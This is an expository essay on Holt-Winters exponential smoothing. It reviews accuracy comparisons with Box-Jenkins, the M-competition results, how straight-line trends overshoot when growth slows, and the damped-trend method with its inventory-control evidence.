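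The Box-Jenkins forecasts were more accurate for about two-thirds of the series, a result that Chatfield also reports for a similar study by Reid. The advantage shrank as the horizon grew. Newbold and Granger also found that averaging Holt-Winters with another automatic method, stepwise autoregression, came close to the accuracy of Box-Jenkins. They accepted that Box-Jenkins needed much more time and skill. In the published discussion of their paper, which Simmons quotes, an official of Britain's National Economic Development Office doubted that even Newbold would run thousands of such analyses once a year.

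Chatfield objected that the comparison used an expert's judgment for Box-Jenkins but not for Holt-Winters. Newbold gave him seven monthly series on which Box-Jenkins had done much better. On the six seasonal series, the mean squared error of Box-Jenkins had been between 0.4 and 0.7 times that of Holt-Winters. Chatfield then made the kind of adjustments a careful user of Holt-Winters would make.

- **Seasonal pattern.** The largest gain, a cut of more than half in the mean squared error, came from dropping the seasonal factors for the television licences. Newbold and Granger's Box-Jenkins model had cut it by only 30% to 40%, though from their own Holt-Winters forecasts, which Chatfield could not reproduce exactly.
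- **Early data.** Leaving out early years with a different seasonal pattern gave no improvement on average.
- **Runs of errors.** One-step errors often came in runs of the same sign. Chatfield added a share of the latest error to the next forecast, setting the share from the fitting period. Among the five series where the runs were statistically significant, four improved by an average of 23% and one got 2% worse.

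The correction for runs doesn't help at long horizons, because the share shrinks by the same factor with each month ahead. For Belgian unemployment the share was 0.42 at one month, which makes it 0.07 at three months and practically zero at twelve.

Chatfield also found that the usual advice on constants was unreliable. Textbooks suggested weights of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the level, but his fitted level weights ran from 0.2 to 0.8. The seasonal weight was 1.0 for four of the six seasonal series, so each new seasonal factor replaced the old one. He concluded that forecasters should always estimate the constants rather than guess them.

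His tests of starting values also show that errors in the fitting period can be a poor guide to forecast accuracy. For Belgian unemployment, Newbold and Granger's one-year rule gave a mean squared error 55% higher than his two-year rule in the fitting period, but 41% lower in the test period. He leaned towards the one-year rule because it was simple and did somewhat better on average in the test period.

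Chatfield argues convincingly that automatic use had understated the accuracy of Holt-Winters, because he could have made these changes without seeing the test months. His evidence is narrow, though, because he applied the multiplicative version to seven series chosen because Holt-Winters had done badly on them, and he measured only one-step errors. His results do not show how a carefully adjusted additive Holt-Winters would have compared with Box-Jenkins twelve months ahead.

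### Starting values on 1,001 series

Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tested starting values on a much larger scale, with the 1,001 series of the M-competition. They combined seven starting rules with five fitting criteria and applied them to simple smoothing, Holt's method and a damped version of Holt's method, in which the slope shrinks with each month ahead. They deseasonalised the seasonal series first. They left out Winters's method because earlier results had shown its forecasts were very similar to Holt's. The figures are therefore for Holt's method on deseasonalised data, not for additive Holt-Winters.

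This table gives the MAPE in the test periods, when the fit minimised squared one-step errors:

| Method and starting values | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt, level and slope both zero | 8.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 34.8 |
| Holt, regression on time | 8.7 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 33.6 |
| Holt, first few observations | 8.8 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 42.5 |
| Simple smoothing, average of the series | 8.7 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 26.1 |
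| Damped trend, regression on time | 8.5 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 27.4 |

The columns for one and six steps average yearly, quarterly and monthly series, while those for twelve and eighteen steps contain only monthly series.

For simple smoothing and the damped trend, the choice of starting rule hardly mattered, and the best and worst rules had the same twelve-step MAPE. Makridakis and Hibon cite Gardner's explanation that the fitted constants compensate for different starting values. For Holt's method, the rules also performed almost equally one step ahead, but their twelve-step MAPE ranged from 19.4 to 26.0. A twelve-step forecast adds the slope twelve times, so a small error in the slope matters much more than it does one step ahead. The worst rule estimates the slope from only four observations.

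Of the seven rules, starting both the level and the slope at zero did best on the 1,001 series. Makridakis and Hibon included this seemingly absurd rule because the huge first errors pull the estimates towards the data quickly. But on 261 monthly telecommunications series with strong downward trends, zero starts gave Holt's method an average MAPE of 18.9%, against 9.1% when regression on time set the starting values. Regression is safer, even though it came only third on the 1,001 series.

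The fitting criterion affected accuracy about as little as the starting rule did, except that minimising the median percentage error raised the twelve-step MAPE of Holt's method from 21.3 to 33.0. All five criteria used one-step errors, and Makridakis and Hibon urged research on fitting for longer horizons.

### Fitting for twelve months ahead

One-step errors depend so little on the slope that fitting to them can give a poor slope constant. Suppose a series has a fixed slope, so that the correct constants are α = 0.3 and β = 0, but a forecaster uses Holt's method with β = 0.03. The estimated slope then moves a little with every random error. In the long run, this raises the root-mean-square error by only 2.5% one month ahead, but by about 25% twelve months ahead. With five years of data, random variation can easily hide a 2.5% difference, so a one-step fit may well give the worse constant.

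The alternative is to choose the constants that minimise the squared errors of twelve-month forecasts. Its effect on the constants follows from the updating equations. As in the one-month update, each new error e changes the forecast for the target month by (α + jβ)e, where j is the number of months still to go. The twelve-month error is therefore the last one-step error plus all eleven revisions:

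twelve-month error = e₁₂ + (α + β)e₁₁ + (α + 2β)e₁₀ + … + (α + 11β)e₁

Here e₁ is the one-step error in the first month after the origin and e₁₂ is the one in the target month. The constants affect a one-step fit only through the size of the errors, but in a twelve-month fit they also multiply the errors, and β is itself multiplied by up to 11. If the one-step errors are independent with variance σ², the twelve-month error has variance 3.63σ² with α = 0.3 and β = 0.03, and 1.99σ² with the same α and β = 0.

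A twelve-month fit therefore tends to give constants closer to zero, especially the slope constant β. But if the slope changes and β is too small, the one-step errors come in long runs of the same sign. They then add up in the sum instead of partly cancelling, which pushes the fitted β back up.

Fitting the constants to twelve-month errors leaves less data to work with. If a forecaster has 60 months and uses the first 24 as a run-in, there are 36 one-step errors but only 25 twelve-month errors. The twelve-month errors overlap heavily and cover just three separate years, so one unusual year can determine the constants. If the method describes the series correctly, the one-step fit estimates the same constants and uses the data better. The twelve-month fit is more attractive when the method is only an approximation, as a straight-line trend usually is.

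Economists face the same choice with vector autoregressions, which forecast several series together from their recent values. They can fit the model one step ahead and apply it repeatedly, or fit it directly to the horizon of interest. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) combines each option with a prior distribution that shrinks the estimates, and chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data. A similar compromise for Holt-Winters would be to keep the one-step fit and add a penalty on β, which would steady the slope without relying on a handful of overlapping twelve-month errors.

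## The 1982 forecasting competition, and why a straight-line trend overshoots

Choosing the constants for a twelve-month horizon is worthwhile only if forecasts from an ordinary one-step fit are badly wrong by month twelve. Much of the evidence that they are comes from the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis of the French business school INSEAD ran in the early 1980s. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) reported in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* how accurately 24 methods forecast up to 1,001 series.

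### The series and the methods

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon had published a smaller comparison in 1979, with 111 series. One person ran every method, and critics blamed Makridakis's handling of Box-Jenkins for its poor results. For the 1982 competition, experts ran the methods they knew best.

The organisers chose the series by quota rather than at random, to cover many kinds of data. There were 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly series. Of the monthly series, 203 came from single companies, 183 from whole industries and 156 from national economic data, and 75 were demographic. The experts fitted their methods to all but the last 18 months of each monthly series, the last eight quarters of each quarterly series and the last six years of each yearly series. They then forecast the held-back figures from that one origin.

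Box-Jenkins took an analyst more than an hour per series, so it was applied to only every ninth series, 111 in all. Two other elaborate methods, by Rudolf Lewandowski and Emanuel Parzen, were also applied to only those 111. All but two of the 24 methods ran without human intervention.

Two of the entries matter for Holt-Winters:

- Holt's method on deseasonalised data. The program estimated the seasonal pattern by comparing each month with a moving average, and put it back into the forecasts afterwards.
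- Holt-Winters with multiplicative factors. The program switched to plain Holt for series with no significant seasonal pattern.

The 1982 competition did not include additive Holt-Winters. For both entries, the program chose the constants that minimized the squared one-step errors and set the starting values by backcasting.

Holt-Winters and Holt on deseasonalised data did about equally well. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collects responses from critics and from most of the competition's authors. In it, Gardner wrote that Holt-Winters had a slight edge in most comparisons, while Makridakis concluded from the same results that Holt on deseasonalised data was more accurate. Holt's errors are a reasonable guide to the slope's effect in Holt-Winters, because the two methods were so close in accuracy and an additive Holt-Winters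 forecast contains the same term, h times the slope.

### Holt's errors at one, twelve and eighteen steps

Holt's MAPE was 8.7% at one step, 23.9% at twelve and 48.3% at eighteen. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, reprinted these results and ran Holt's method again on the same series, with starting values from a regression on time. This table gives the mean and median absolute percentage errors of both runs:

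| Steps ahead | Original run, mean | Original run, median | Regression starts, mean | Regression starts, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 24.8 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 48.3 | 13.6 | 24.8 | 13.0 |

The yearly series drop out after six steps and the quarterly ones after eight, so the error can fall slightly between eight steps and twelve.

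A few series can greatly change the mean error at eighteen steps. Between twelve and eighteen steps the mean doubled, while the median rose by little more than a third. New starting values then halved the mean but barely affected the median. That 23.5-point drop in the mean, over 617 series, totals about 14,500 points, and cutting the errors of fifteen series by about 1,000 points each would account for all of it. Gardner and McKenzie traced the problem to backcasting, which often gave negative starting forecasts that distorted the fit. Even with regression starting values, Makridakis and Hibon got a mean error of 33.6% at eighteen steps in their later rerun, not 24.8%.

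The mean error at twelve steps is steadier, at 23.9% in the original run, 21.3% in Makridakis and Hibon's and 19.9% in Gardner and McKenzie's. But starting values set by regression did not always help. On the 68 monthly series among the 111, they raised the twelve-step error from 16.5% to 19.0%.

The errors of nearly every method grow with the horizon, so the growth alone doesn't prove the trend was at fault. The comparison with simple smoothing, which has no slope, is better evidence. Simple smoothing had a twelve-step error of 16.9% in Makridakis and Hibon's rerun, well below any of the three figures for Holt. If the trends in these series had mostly continued, leaving out the slope would have made the forecasts worse.

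The original rankings show the same pattern. Makridakis and colleagues ranked 21 methods on every series and averaged the ranks. On yearly data, Holt's method came about one place ahead of simple smoothing. On monthly data, Holt's method came 0.15 of a place behind simple smoothing, and Holt-Winters came 0.11 behind. These monthly differences are tiny, but estimating a slope ought to improve the forecasts. Robert McLaughlin, a forecasting consultant who contributed to the commentary, compared fifteen methods on the 68 monthly series over twelve months. Only six beat a forecast that repeated the last deseasonalised value, so the others gained nothing from modelling more than the seasonal pattern.

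Lewandowski's method was the most accurate at long horizons. It shrinks the trend as the horizon grows, an idea that later became the damped trend.

The organisers also tried choosing the best smoothing constants separately for each forecast horizon, which meant running Holt's method eighteen times on each monthly series. They found no significant difference in accuracy, which suggests that poorly chosen constants were not the main problem.

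### What the critics objected to

Paul Newbold, who had himself run Holt-Winters automatically in a study with Granger, complained that nearly all the methods in the 1982 competition had run without human thought. He argued that sensible forecasters plot their data and look for outliers before doing anything else. Robert Fildes, who ran one of the competing methods, replied that a company may need forecasts for many thousands of products each week and can't give each series individual attention. Winters designed his method for that use, so the objection has less force against Holt-Winters than against Box-Jenkins. It still has some force when growth flattens, because a planner who plots the series may see the bend, while an automatic program uses only the one-step errors.

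Newbold also pointed out that formal tests of significance make no sense without a random sample. Fildes answered that agricultural experiments don't start with random fields either. The quotas do limit what the competition can prove about trends in general, because a different mix of series might contain more trends that persist. Newbold thought that careful case studies would teach forecasters more than another competition. The organisers mention his criticism in their summary on the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition* page, but add that later competitions replicated the main findings, including that complex methods don't necessarily forecast better than simple ones.

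David Pack, a statistician at Union Carbide, objected to the competition's use of a single forecast origin and to its averages across different series and horizons. He had studied a Box-Jenkins model of monthly airline traffic and found that errors at different horizons from the same origin were strongly correlated. Eighteen forecasts from one origin are therefore much weaker evidence than eighteen separate tests.

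Two of the competition's authors, Robert Carbone and Allan Andersen, checked whether using a single forecast origin affected the results. They moved the origin through the held-back data of the 111 series, which gave 1,528 one-step forecasts instead of 111. The MAPE fell from 10.3% to 9.8% for Box-Jenkins and rose from 9.8% to 10.2% for Carbone's own method. Carbone considered these changes minor, although they reversed the order of the two methods. The check covered only one-step forecasts, and a single origin is a bigger risk at twelve months, where one bad year can distort every forecast for a series.

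Pack criticized the paper itself because he counted about 17,000 numbers in its tables and found little explanation of them. Makridakis replied that tables were added and text was cut with each revision, because participants objected to interpretations and asked for the tables in which their own methods did well.

### When the slope changes at the origin or later

The shop in the earlier examples has a level of 1,000 at the origin and grows by 10 a month. In general, let the level at the origin be L, the slope b, and the fall in the slope δ. The forecast of the level h months ahead is L + hb. If the slope falls at the origin, the actual level is L + h(b − δ), and the difference is

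overshoot = δh

The seasonal terms are the same in the forecast and the actual figure, so they cancel. For the shop, δ is 10, so the overshoot at twelve months is 120.

If growth continues for c more months before it slows, the level rises by b for c months and by b − δ for the other h − c. For horizons beyond c,

overshoot = δ(h − c)

and up to month c the forecast is exactly right. If the shop's growth stops six months after the origin, the forecast for next December is 60 too high. If the stop is equally likely to come at any of the twelve month-ends from the origin on, the overshoot at month twelve averages 65.

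Growth often fades instead of stopping. If the slope falls by d each month, the overshoot is the sum of all the monthly shortfalls, d + 2d + … + hd, which is

overshoot = d × h(h + 1) / 2

When the shop's growth fades evenly from 10 to zero over the year, d is 10/12. The forecast then overshoots by less than 1 unit next month, 17.5 at six months and 65 at twelve, so the error almost quadruples when the horizon doubles from six months to twelve. A forecaster who checks only the next few months is likely to miss the error.

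No values of α and β can reduce the overshoot in any of these cases, because all the data came before the change. Only a smaller trend in the forecast or information from outside the series would help. A planner who buys a whole year's stock at once can end up with more excess stock. If growth stops at the forecast origin, the monthly overshoots of 10, 20, … 120 units add up to 780, on sales of 12,000.

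### When the slope changed before the origin

As new data arrive, the estimates adjust, but they lag behind the change. We can calculate the lag by ignoring random variation and holding the seasonal terms at their correct values. Let u be the estimated level minus the true level, and v the estimated slope minus the true slope. Just before the change takes effect, u is 0 and v is δ.

Next month's forecast is then too high by u + v, so the one-step error is −(u + v). The method adds α times the error to the level and β times the error to the slope, which gives

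new u = (1 − α)(u + v)

new v = v − β(u + v)

and an overshoot h months ahead of

u + hv

The second of these lines contains a useful result. Each month the estimated slope changes by β times the one-step error, so its total change is β times the sum of the errors. To bring the slope down by δ, the one-step errors must add up to

−δ / β

For the shop, with β = 0.03, that is −333, so the next-month forecasts have to be too high by a total of 333 units, a third of an average month's sales, before the slope is right again. These errors are unavoidable because the method corrects the slope only in response to forecast errors.

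α does not appear in this total, but it affects how long the correction takes. A large α brings the level down quickly, which keeps the one-step errors small, and small errors move the slope only a little. With α = 1, the level is always exactly right and the slope's error shrinks by just 3% a month. After a year the estimated slope is still 6.9, against 2.9 with α = 0.3. A forecaster who raises α to make the method react faster gets better forecasts for next month, but slows down the correction of the slope.

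The two updating lines also combine into one rule for the errors alone:

next error = (2 − α − β) × latest error − (1 − α) × the error before that

If (α + β)² is less than 4β, the solution of this rule oscillates, and the estimated slope falls below the true slope before it settles. In the commentary, Gardner wrote that with both constants at 0.1 in the weighted-average form (so β = 0.01 here), a single shock makes Holt's method oscillate for 72 periods. He added that the oscillation didn't seem to harm accuracy in practice, since simulations rarely found a significant difference between Holt's method and Brown's, which does not oscillate.

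### Growth that falls from 10 a month to zero

Suppose the shop's growth stops after December, and α is 0.3. January's forecast is 10 too high. The error of −10 lowers the level by 3, leaving it 7 too high, and with β = 0.03 the slope falls from 10 to 9.7. February's forecast is then 7 + 9.7 = 16.7 too high. The error grows to about −24 in the fifth and sixth months and then shrinks slowly.

For each month listed, the table shows the estimated slope and the overshoot of a forecast made that month for twelve months later. A negative overshoot means the forecast is too low.

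| Months since growth stopped | Slope, β = 0.03 | Twelve-month overshoot | Slope, β = 0.15 | Twelve-month overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 120 | 10.0 | 120 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 123 | 8.5 | 109 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 117 | 3.6 | 55 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 94 | −1.7 | −15 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 68 | −2.1 | −26 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 46 | −0.4 | −7 |

With β = 0.03, the overshoot of the twelve-month forecast grows before it shrinks. The new January figure lowers the forecast for any given month, but the twelve-month forecast now reaches one month further, and the method adds growth for that month too. The overshoot takes ten months to halve. Six months after the change it is 94, of which 17 comes from the level and 77 from the slope.

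These errors are hard to notice in time. The one-step error peaks at 24, about 2.4% of sales, when the twelve-month forecast is more than 100 too high. If sales vary at random with a standard deviation of 50, a planner who looks only at last month's error will probably see nothing unusual. A running total of the errors would give a better warning, because it would pass 100 after the sixth month.

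With β = 0.15, the errors have to add up to only −67, and the twelve-month overshoot falls to 55 after three months. But the slope then drops below zero. After six months the forecast is 15 too low, and after eight it is 28 too low, although sales have been flat throughout. A constant this large would also make the slope respond to random variation, which makes forecasts less accurate when the trend is steady.

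The two columns of overshoots differ greatly, although the sales are identical. *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* (1967), a paper in *Management Science*, had already made the general point that how errors grow with the forecasting period depends on the smoothing constants as well as its length.

### When the seasonal terms update as well

So far the seasonal terms have stayed fixed. If they update too, the one-step errors, level and slope are the same as with fixed terms for the first twelve months, because each month's seasonal term dates from the year before, when growth was still normal.

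The twelve-month forecast does change. Its target is the calendar month that has just ended, and the method has just lowered that month's seasonal term by γ times the size of the error. With β = 0.03 and α = 0.3, the twelve-month overshoots are:

| Months since growth stopped | Fixed seasonal terms | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117 | 115 | 103 |
| 6 | 94 | 92 | 77 |
| 12 | 46 | 44 | 35 |
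| 18 | 18 | 19 | 27 |

A γ of 0.7 corresponds to the seasonal weight of 1.0 in most of Chatfield's multiplicative fits. The level and the seasonal term then add up to the latest sales figure, so the overshoot comes from the slope alone.

Fast seasonal terms help in the first year but do harm in the second, because they slow the correction of the slope. By the second year the method has lowered all twelve terms, by 7 in the first month and 17 in the sixth, although the shop's real seasonal pattern never changed. The lower terms bring next month's forecasts closer to sales, with one-step errors of 2 to 7 in months 13 to 18, compared with 7 to 14 with fixed terms. But the errors must add up to −333 before the slope is right, and smaller errors take longer to reach that total. After eighteen months the estimated slope is 2.3 with γ = 0.7, against 1.1 with fixed seasonal terms.

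Gardner described a similar problem in the commentary. A single large shock leaves part of its effect in one seasonal factor, and the distortion can last for many years. He found no sign in the competition that this hurt the Holt-Winters forecasts, and with a γ of 0.1 the effect on the shop's forecasts is tiny.

### Airline passengers, 1957 to 1959

The airline series that Pack studied is a real example of growth that slowed. It gives the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, and Box and Jenkins made it famous as a test case for their method. The monthly average rose from 328,000 in 1956 to 368,000 in 1957, but only to 381,000 in 1958.

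An additive forecast made at the end of 1957, using that year's growth, would have added about 40,000 to each month of 1957 to predict the same month of 1958. For December 1958 this gives 376,000. The actual figure was 337,000, so the forecast was 12% too high. Over the whole of 1958, the average overshoot was 28,000, or 7%.

Pack used a Box-Jenkins model that carries recent growth forward, much as Holt-Winters does. He made forecasts from seven successive months and published the mean squared error over the twelve months after each. The table sets his results, as multiples of the December figure, next to the growth over the previous year:

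| Origin | Passengers above the same month of 1956 | Mean squared error, relative to the December origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | 48,000 | 1.7 |
| July 1957 | 52,000 | 2.0 |
| August 1957 | 62,000 | 2.4 |
| September 1957 | 49,000 | 2.0 |
| October 1957 | 41,000 | 1.5 |
| November 1957 | 34,000 | 1.5 |
| December 1957 | 30,000 | 1.0 |

Pack offered these figures as evidence that a single forecast origin is unreliable, and did not discuss the slowdown. But the errors were largest for forecasts made from August, when growth was at its peak, and smallest for those made from December, when the data already included some months of slower growth. This pattern would be expected from a trend that overshoots and then gradually adjusts.

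Growth resumed in 1959, when the monthly average rose by 47,000 passengers. A forecaster who had cut the growth rate to match 1958's would have predicted about 350,000 passengers for December 1959. The actual figure was 405,000, so this forecast was 55,000 too low, a larger error than the previous year's overshoot.

### Why the errors lean towards overshoot

The equations treat a rise in the slope the same way as a fall. If the shop's growth doubles to 20 a month, next December's sales are 1,250 against a forecast of 1,130, and every overshoot in the tables becomes an equal undershoot. Yet Gardner and McKenzie reported that methods with a straight-line trend typically overshot at long horizons. The reason for this bias must lie in the data, or in how forecasters choose series and measure errors.

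**Noisy slope estimates.** Random variation pushes some estimated slopes up and others down. A steep estimate is more likely to be one that chance has exaggerated, so on average the true slope is closer to zero. Suppose the true slopes of many series vary around zero with standard deviation T, the errors in estimating them have standard deviation N, and both are normally distributed. The true slope is then on average

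estimated slope × T² / (T² + N²)

With α = 0.3, β = 0.03 and monthly random variation of 50, N is about 2 in the long run. If T is also 2, series with an estimated slope of 4 have an average true slope of 2, so their twelve-month forecasts are 24 too high on average. This happens even if no series changes its growth rate. Forecasts for falling series are likewise too low on average. "Overshoot" in this wider sense means going too far in the direction of the estimated trend.

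This explanation fits the competition well. Gardner and McKenzie found a strong trend in most of the yearly series among the 111, and far more erratic trends in the monthly and quarterly ones. Holt's method was more accurate than simple smoothing on yearly data and slightly less accurate on monthly data. Fildes, in his reply to the critics, also concluded that trends typically don't persist. Where they do, as in the 261 telecommunications series with their strong downward trends, T is large compared with N and a straight line forecasts well.

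Growth slows when a shop runs out of new customers, a factory reaches its capacity, or most households that want a television have one, but a straight-line forecast keeps rising. A straight-line forecast can also fall below zero, which sales can't do. If an item sells 100 a month and sales are falling by 10 a month, the straight-line forecast for a year ahead is −20 a month. If sales instead keep falling by 10% a month, the item will still sell about 28 a month after a year.

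Saturation alone can't explain the overshoot, because growth speeds up before it slows down. If a new product's sales follow an S-shaped curve, forecasts should be too low in the first half of the curve and too high in the second. But Holt-Winters needs at least two years of data before it can start, and by then many products have probably passed their fastest growth.

Companies tend to forecast products that have become important, often because they have just grown quickly. Some of that growth came from luck or one-off events and will not be repeated, so series picked for their recent growth will slow down more often than they speed up. The M-competition's quotas may have had a similar effect, though the published results include no test of this.

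The dates of the series seem a less likely cause. Makridakis and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between series that ended before 1974 and later ones, although many forecasters believed that forecasting had become harder after the oil shock of 1973–74, which slowed growth in many countries. They also found no significant difference between series that ended during or just before a recession and all the others.

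MAPE gives the same miss more weight when actual sales are low, so it makes overshoots look worse than undershoots. If sales are positive, a percentage error can exceed 100% only when the forecast is negative or more than double the actual figure. The few huge errors behind the 48.3% at eighteen steps must therefore have come from such forecasts, which a straight-line trend produces when it extends a steep rise or fall too far.

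The published averages don't show how common overshoots were across the competition, because all five measures ignore the sign of the error. The International Institute of Forecasters (IIF) still offers the 1,001 series and both the Holt and Winters forecasts for download, so anyone can count the overshoots.

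## Damped trends since 1985

When growth stops after the forecast origin, no choice of smoothing constants can prevent the overshoot, because the data contain no sign of the change. The forecaster can still project less growth than the latest slope implies. In the early 1980s, Everette Gardner directed operations analysis for a US Navy supply office, where forecasts of demand for repair parts were often too high and left excess stock. Gardner (2015) recalls in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that this problem led him to work with Ed McKenzie, a statistician then visiting the Naval Postgraduate School, on a trend that flattens as the horizon grows.

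### A slope that shrinks each month

Gardner and McKenzie multiplied the slope by a damping factor φ wherever it appears in Holt's method. They published that version in 1985 and added seasonal terms in 1989. The additive seasonal version, in error-correction form, is:

- level: Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ
- slope: bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + βeₜ
- seasonal term: sₜ = sₜ₋₁₂ + γeₜ
- forecast for h months ahead: level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope + seasonal term

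With φ = 1 these are the ordinary additive Holt-Winters equations. With φ = 0 the slope disappears and only the level and the seasonal terms remain. In between, each month ahead adds less growth than the one before. If the slope is 10 and φ is 0.9, the forecast level rises by 9 in the first month, 8.1 in the second and 7.3 in the third. This table gives the total rise for several values of φ:

| Horizon | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 1 |
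|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 6 months | 29.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 | 55.9 | 60 |
| 12 months | 37.3 | 64.6 | 87.3 | 105.5 | 120 |
| No limit | 40 | 90 | 190 | 490 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is the level plus the slope times φ / (1 − φ). For the shop, with a level of 1,000 and a slope of 10, the ceiling is 1,090 when φ is 0.9. A program can store the ceiling instead of adding up the powers of φ each time. The level forecast for twelve months ahead is then 1,090 − 0.9¹² × 90, or 1,064.6.

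Damping also makes the forecasts less sensitive to random variation. With α = 0.3, β = 0.03 and γ = 0.1, an ordinary Holt-Winters forecast for the same month next year changes by 76% of the latest one-step error. A damped forecast with φ = 0.9 changes by 59%.

Some programs start damping at the second month instead of the first, following a 2002 paper by Rob Hyndman and colleagues. The sum is then 1 + φ + … + φʰ⁻¹, and the shop's twelve-month rise is 71.8 instead of 64.6. Gardner wrote in his 2005 review that he could see no statistical reason for this. A program that fits the starting slope and β freely should still reach practically the same forecasts either way, because defining the slope as φb instead of b turns the first set of equations into the second, with φβ in place of β. However, the published slopes and values of β from the two versions are not comparable.

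### When damping pays

If the shop's growth stops at the forecast origin, the damped forecast for month twelve is 64.6 too high and the straight-line forecast is 120 too high. If growth continues at 10 a month all year, the damped forecast is 55.4 too low and the straight-line forecast is correct.

Let p be the chance that growth stops. The expected squared errors are

straight line: 120² × p

damped: 64.6² × p + 55.4² × (1 − p)

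The damped forecast has the lower expected squared error when p is above 23%. For any φ, the break-even value of p is half the share of the straight-line rise that damping removes, here half of 55.4 / 120. At six months, damping removes a smaller share of the rise, so the break-even value is 15%.

With absolute instead of squared errors, the straight line has an expected error of 120p, and the damped forecast has 64.6p + 55.4(1 − p). These are equal at p = 50%, whatever the value of φ. Squaring gives one miss of 120 more weight than two misses of 60, so it favours a forecast between the two outcomes. A planner whose costs rise in proportion to the error should keep the straight line unless a stop is more likely than not.

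Growth in a real series can also stop partway through the year, which favors the damped forecast. If growth is equally likely to stop at each of twelve month-ends, starting with the forecast origin, the straight line misses by 65 on average and the damped forecast by 31. Damping also helps because the slope estimate is noisy. In the earlier example, where the true slopes varied as much as the errors in estimating them, the best forecast used half of the estimated slope. Damping with φ = 0.9 has a similar effect over twelve months, giving 54% of the straight-line rise.

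### The test on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on the M-competition series, using the organisers' hold-out months and seasonal indices. They ran Holt's method on deseasonalised data with and without damping, taking the starting values from a regression on time in both cases. Their program set φ and the smoothing constants to minimise the squared one-step errors. The damped version took about five hours to run on the whole collection on an IBM Personal Computer.

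| Steps ahead | Damped, mean error | Straight line, mean error | Damped, median error | Straight line, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |

At twelve steps, where only monthly series remain, damping cut the mean absolute percentage error by 3.2 points but the median by only 0.9. Much of the gain therefore came from series with very large errors, and the typical series improved little. The contrast is greater in the subset of 111 series, where the mean at twelve steps fell from 19.0% to 13.6% while the median rose slightly, from 7.5% to 7.9%.

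In their rerun, Makridakis and Hibon found a similar gain from damping at twelve steps, but simple smoothing, which ignores the trend, did slightly better on these monthly series.

Damped-trend smoothing should have an advantage over simple smoothing on series whose trends last, because the fitted φ can then stay near 1. Among the 111 series, the program damped the trend in only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had a strong trend, and in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones. Damping left average accuracy about the same on the yearly series and improved it on the others. Lewandowski's method, which damped every trend, forecast well below the data when a strong trend continued.

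### The seasonal version of 1989

The 1985 results are for deseasonalised data. Gardner and McKenzie (1989), in *Seasonal Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trends*, tested damped Holt-Winters itself, in an additive and a multiplicative version, on 60 seasonal series from the M-competition. These are the mean absolute percentage errors:

| Steps ahead | Damped additive | Damped multiplicative | Straight-line multiplicative | Box-Jenkins |
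|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 18 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| Average of all steps | 13.9 | 13.8 | 18.1 | 17.2 |

The comparison omits straight-line additive Holt-Winters, so it does not measure the effect of damping on the additive method. The gap between 13.3 and 14.9 at twelve steps reflects both damping and the difference in seasonal form. The two multiplicative methods have the same seasonal form, and damping appears to reduce their error by 2.4 points.

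Even that figure probably overstates the benefit of damping. Gardner and McKenzie took the straight-line results from the 1982 competition, which used troublesome backcast starting values. One step ahead, where damping removes at most one month's share of the growth, the gap between the methods is 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 in the 1985 test, which used the same starting rule for both. Different starting values or a different search for the constants could explain much of the one-step gap and some of the gap at twelve steps.

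The additive and multiplicative versions were almost equally accurate overall. Gardner and McKenzie explained that few of the seasonal patterns were purely additive or multiplicative, and that many series switched between seasonal and nonseasonal behaviour. They also found that successive errors left after fitting were significantly correlated in 7% of the series when they used damping, and in more than 30% when they used the straight-line multiplicative method.

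### Spare parts for the Navy

Gardner (1990), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System*, studied what better forecasts are worth to a stock manager, which percentage errors do not measure. His subject was a military supply system with about 50,000 items and eleven supply centres. He simulated nine years of daily operations for the 5,661 items that accounted for more than 80% of customer requisitions, using the actual orders and the system's own reordering rules, and updated the forecasts at the end of each quarter. He compared the forecasts by how long customers waited for out-of-stock items at the same total investment in inventory.

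| Forecasting method | Average delay with $420 million of stock |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last quarter's demand | 41 days |
| Simple smoothing (the system's existing method) | 32 days |
| Damped trend | 26 days |

Managers could instead keep the delay at 32 days and hold about $390 million of stock, a saving of $30 million. The study cost at most $150,000. The savings are simulated, and the full amount would have come only after customers had used up the surplus stock.

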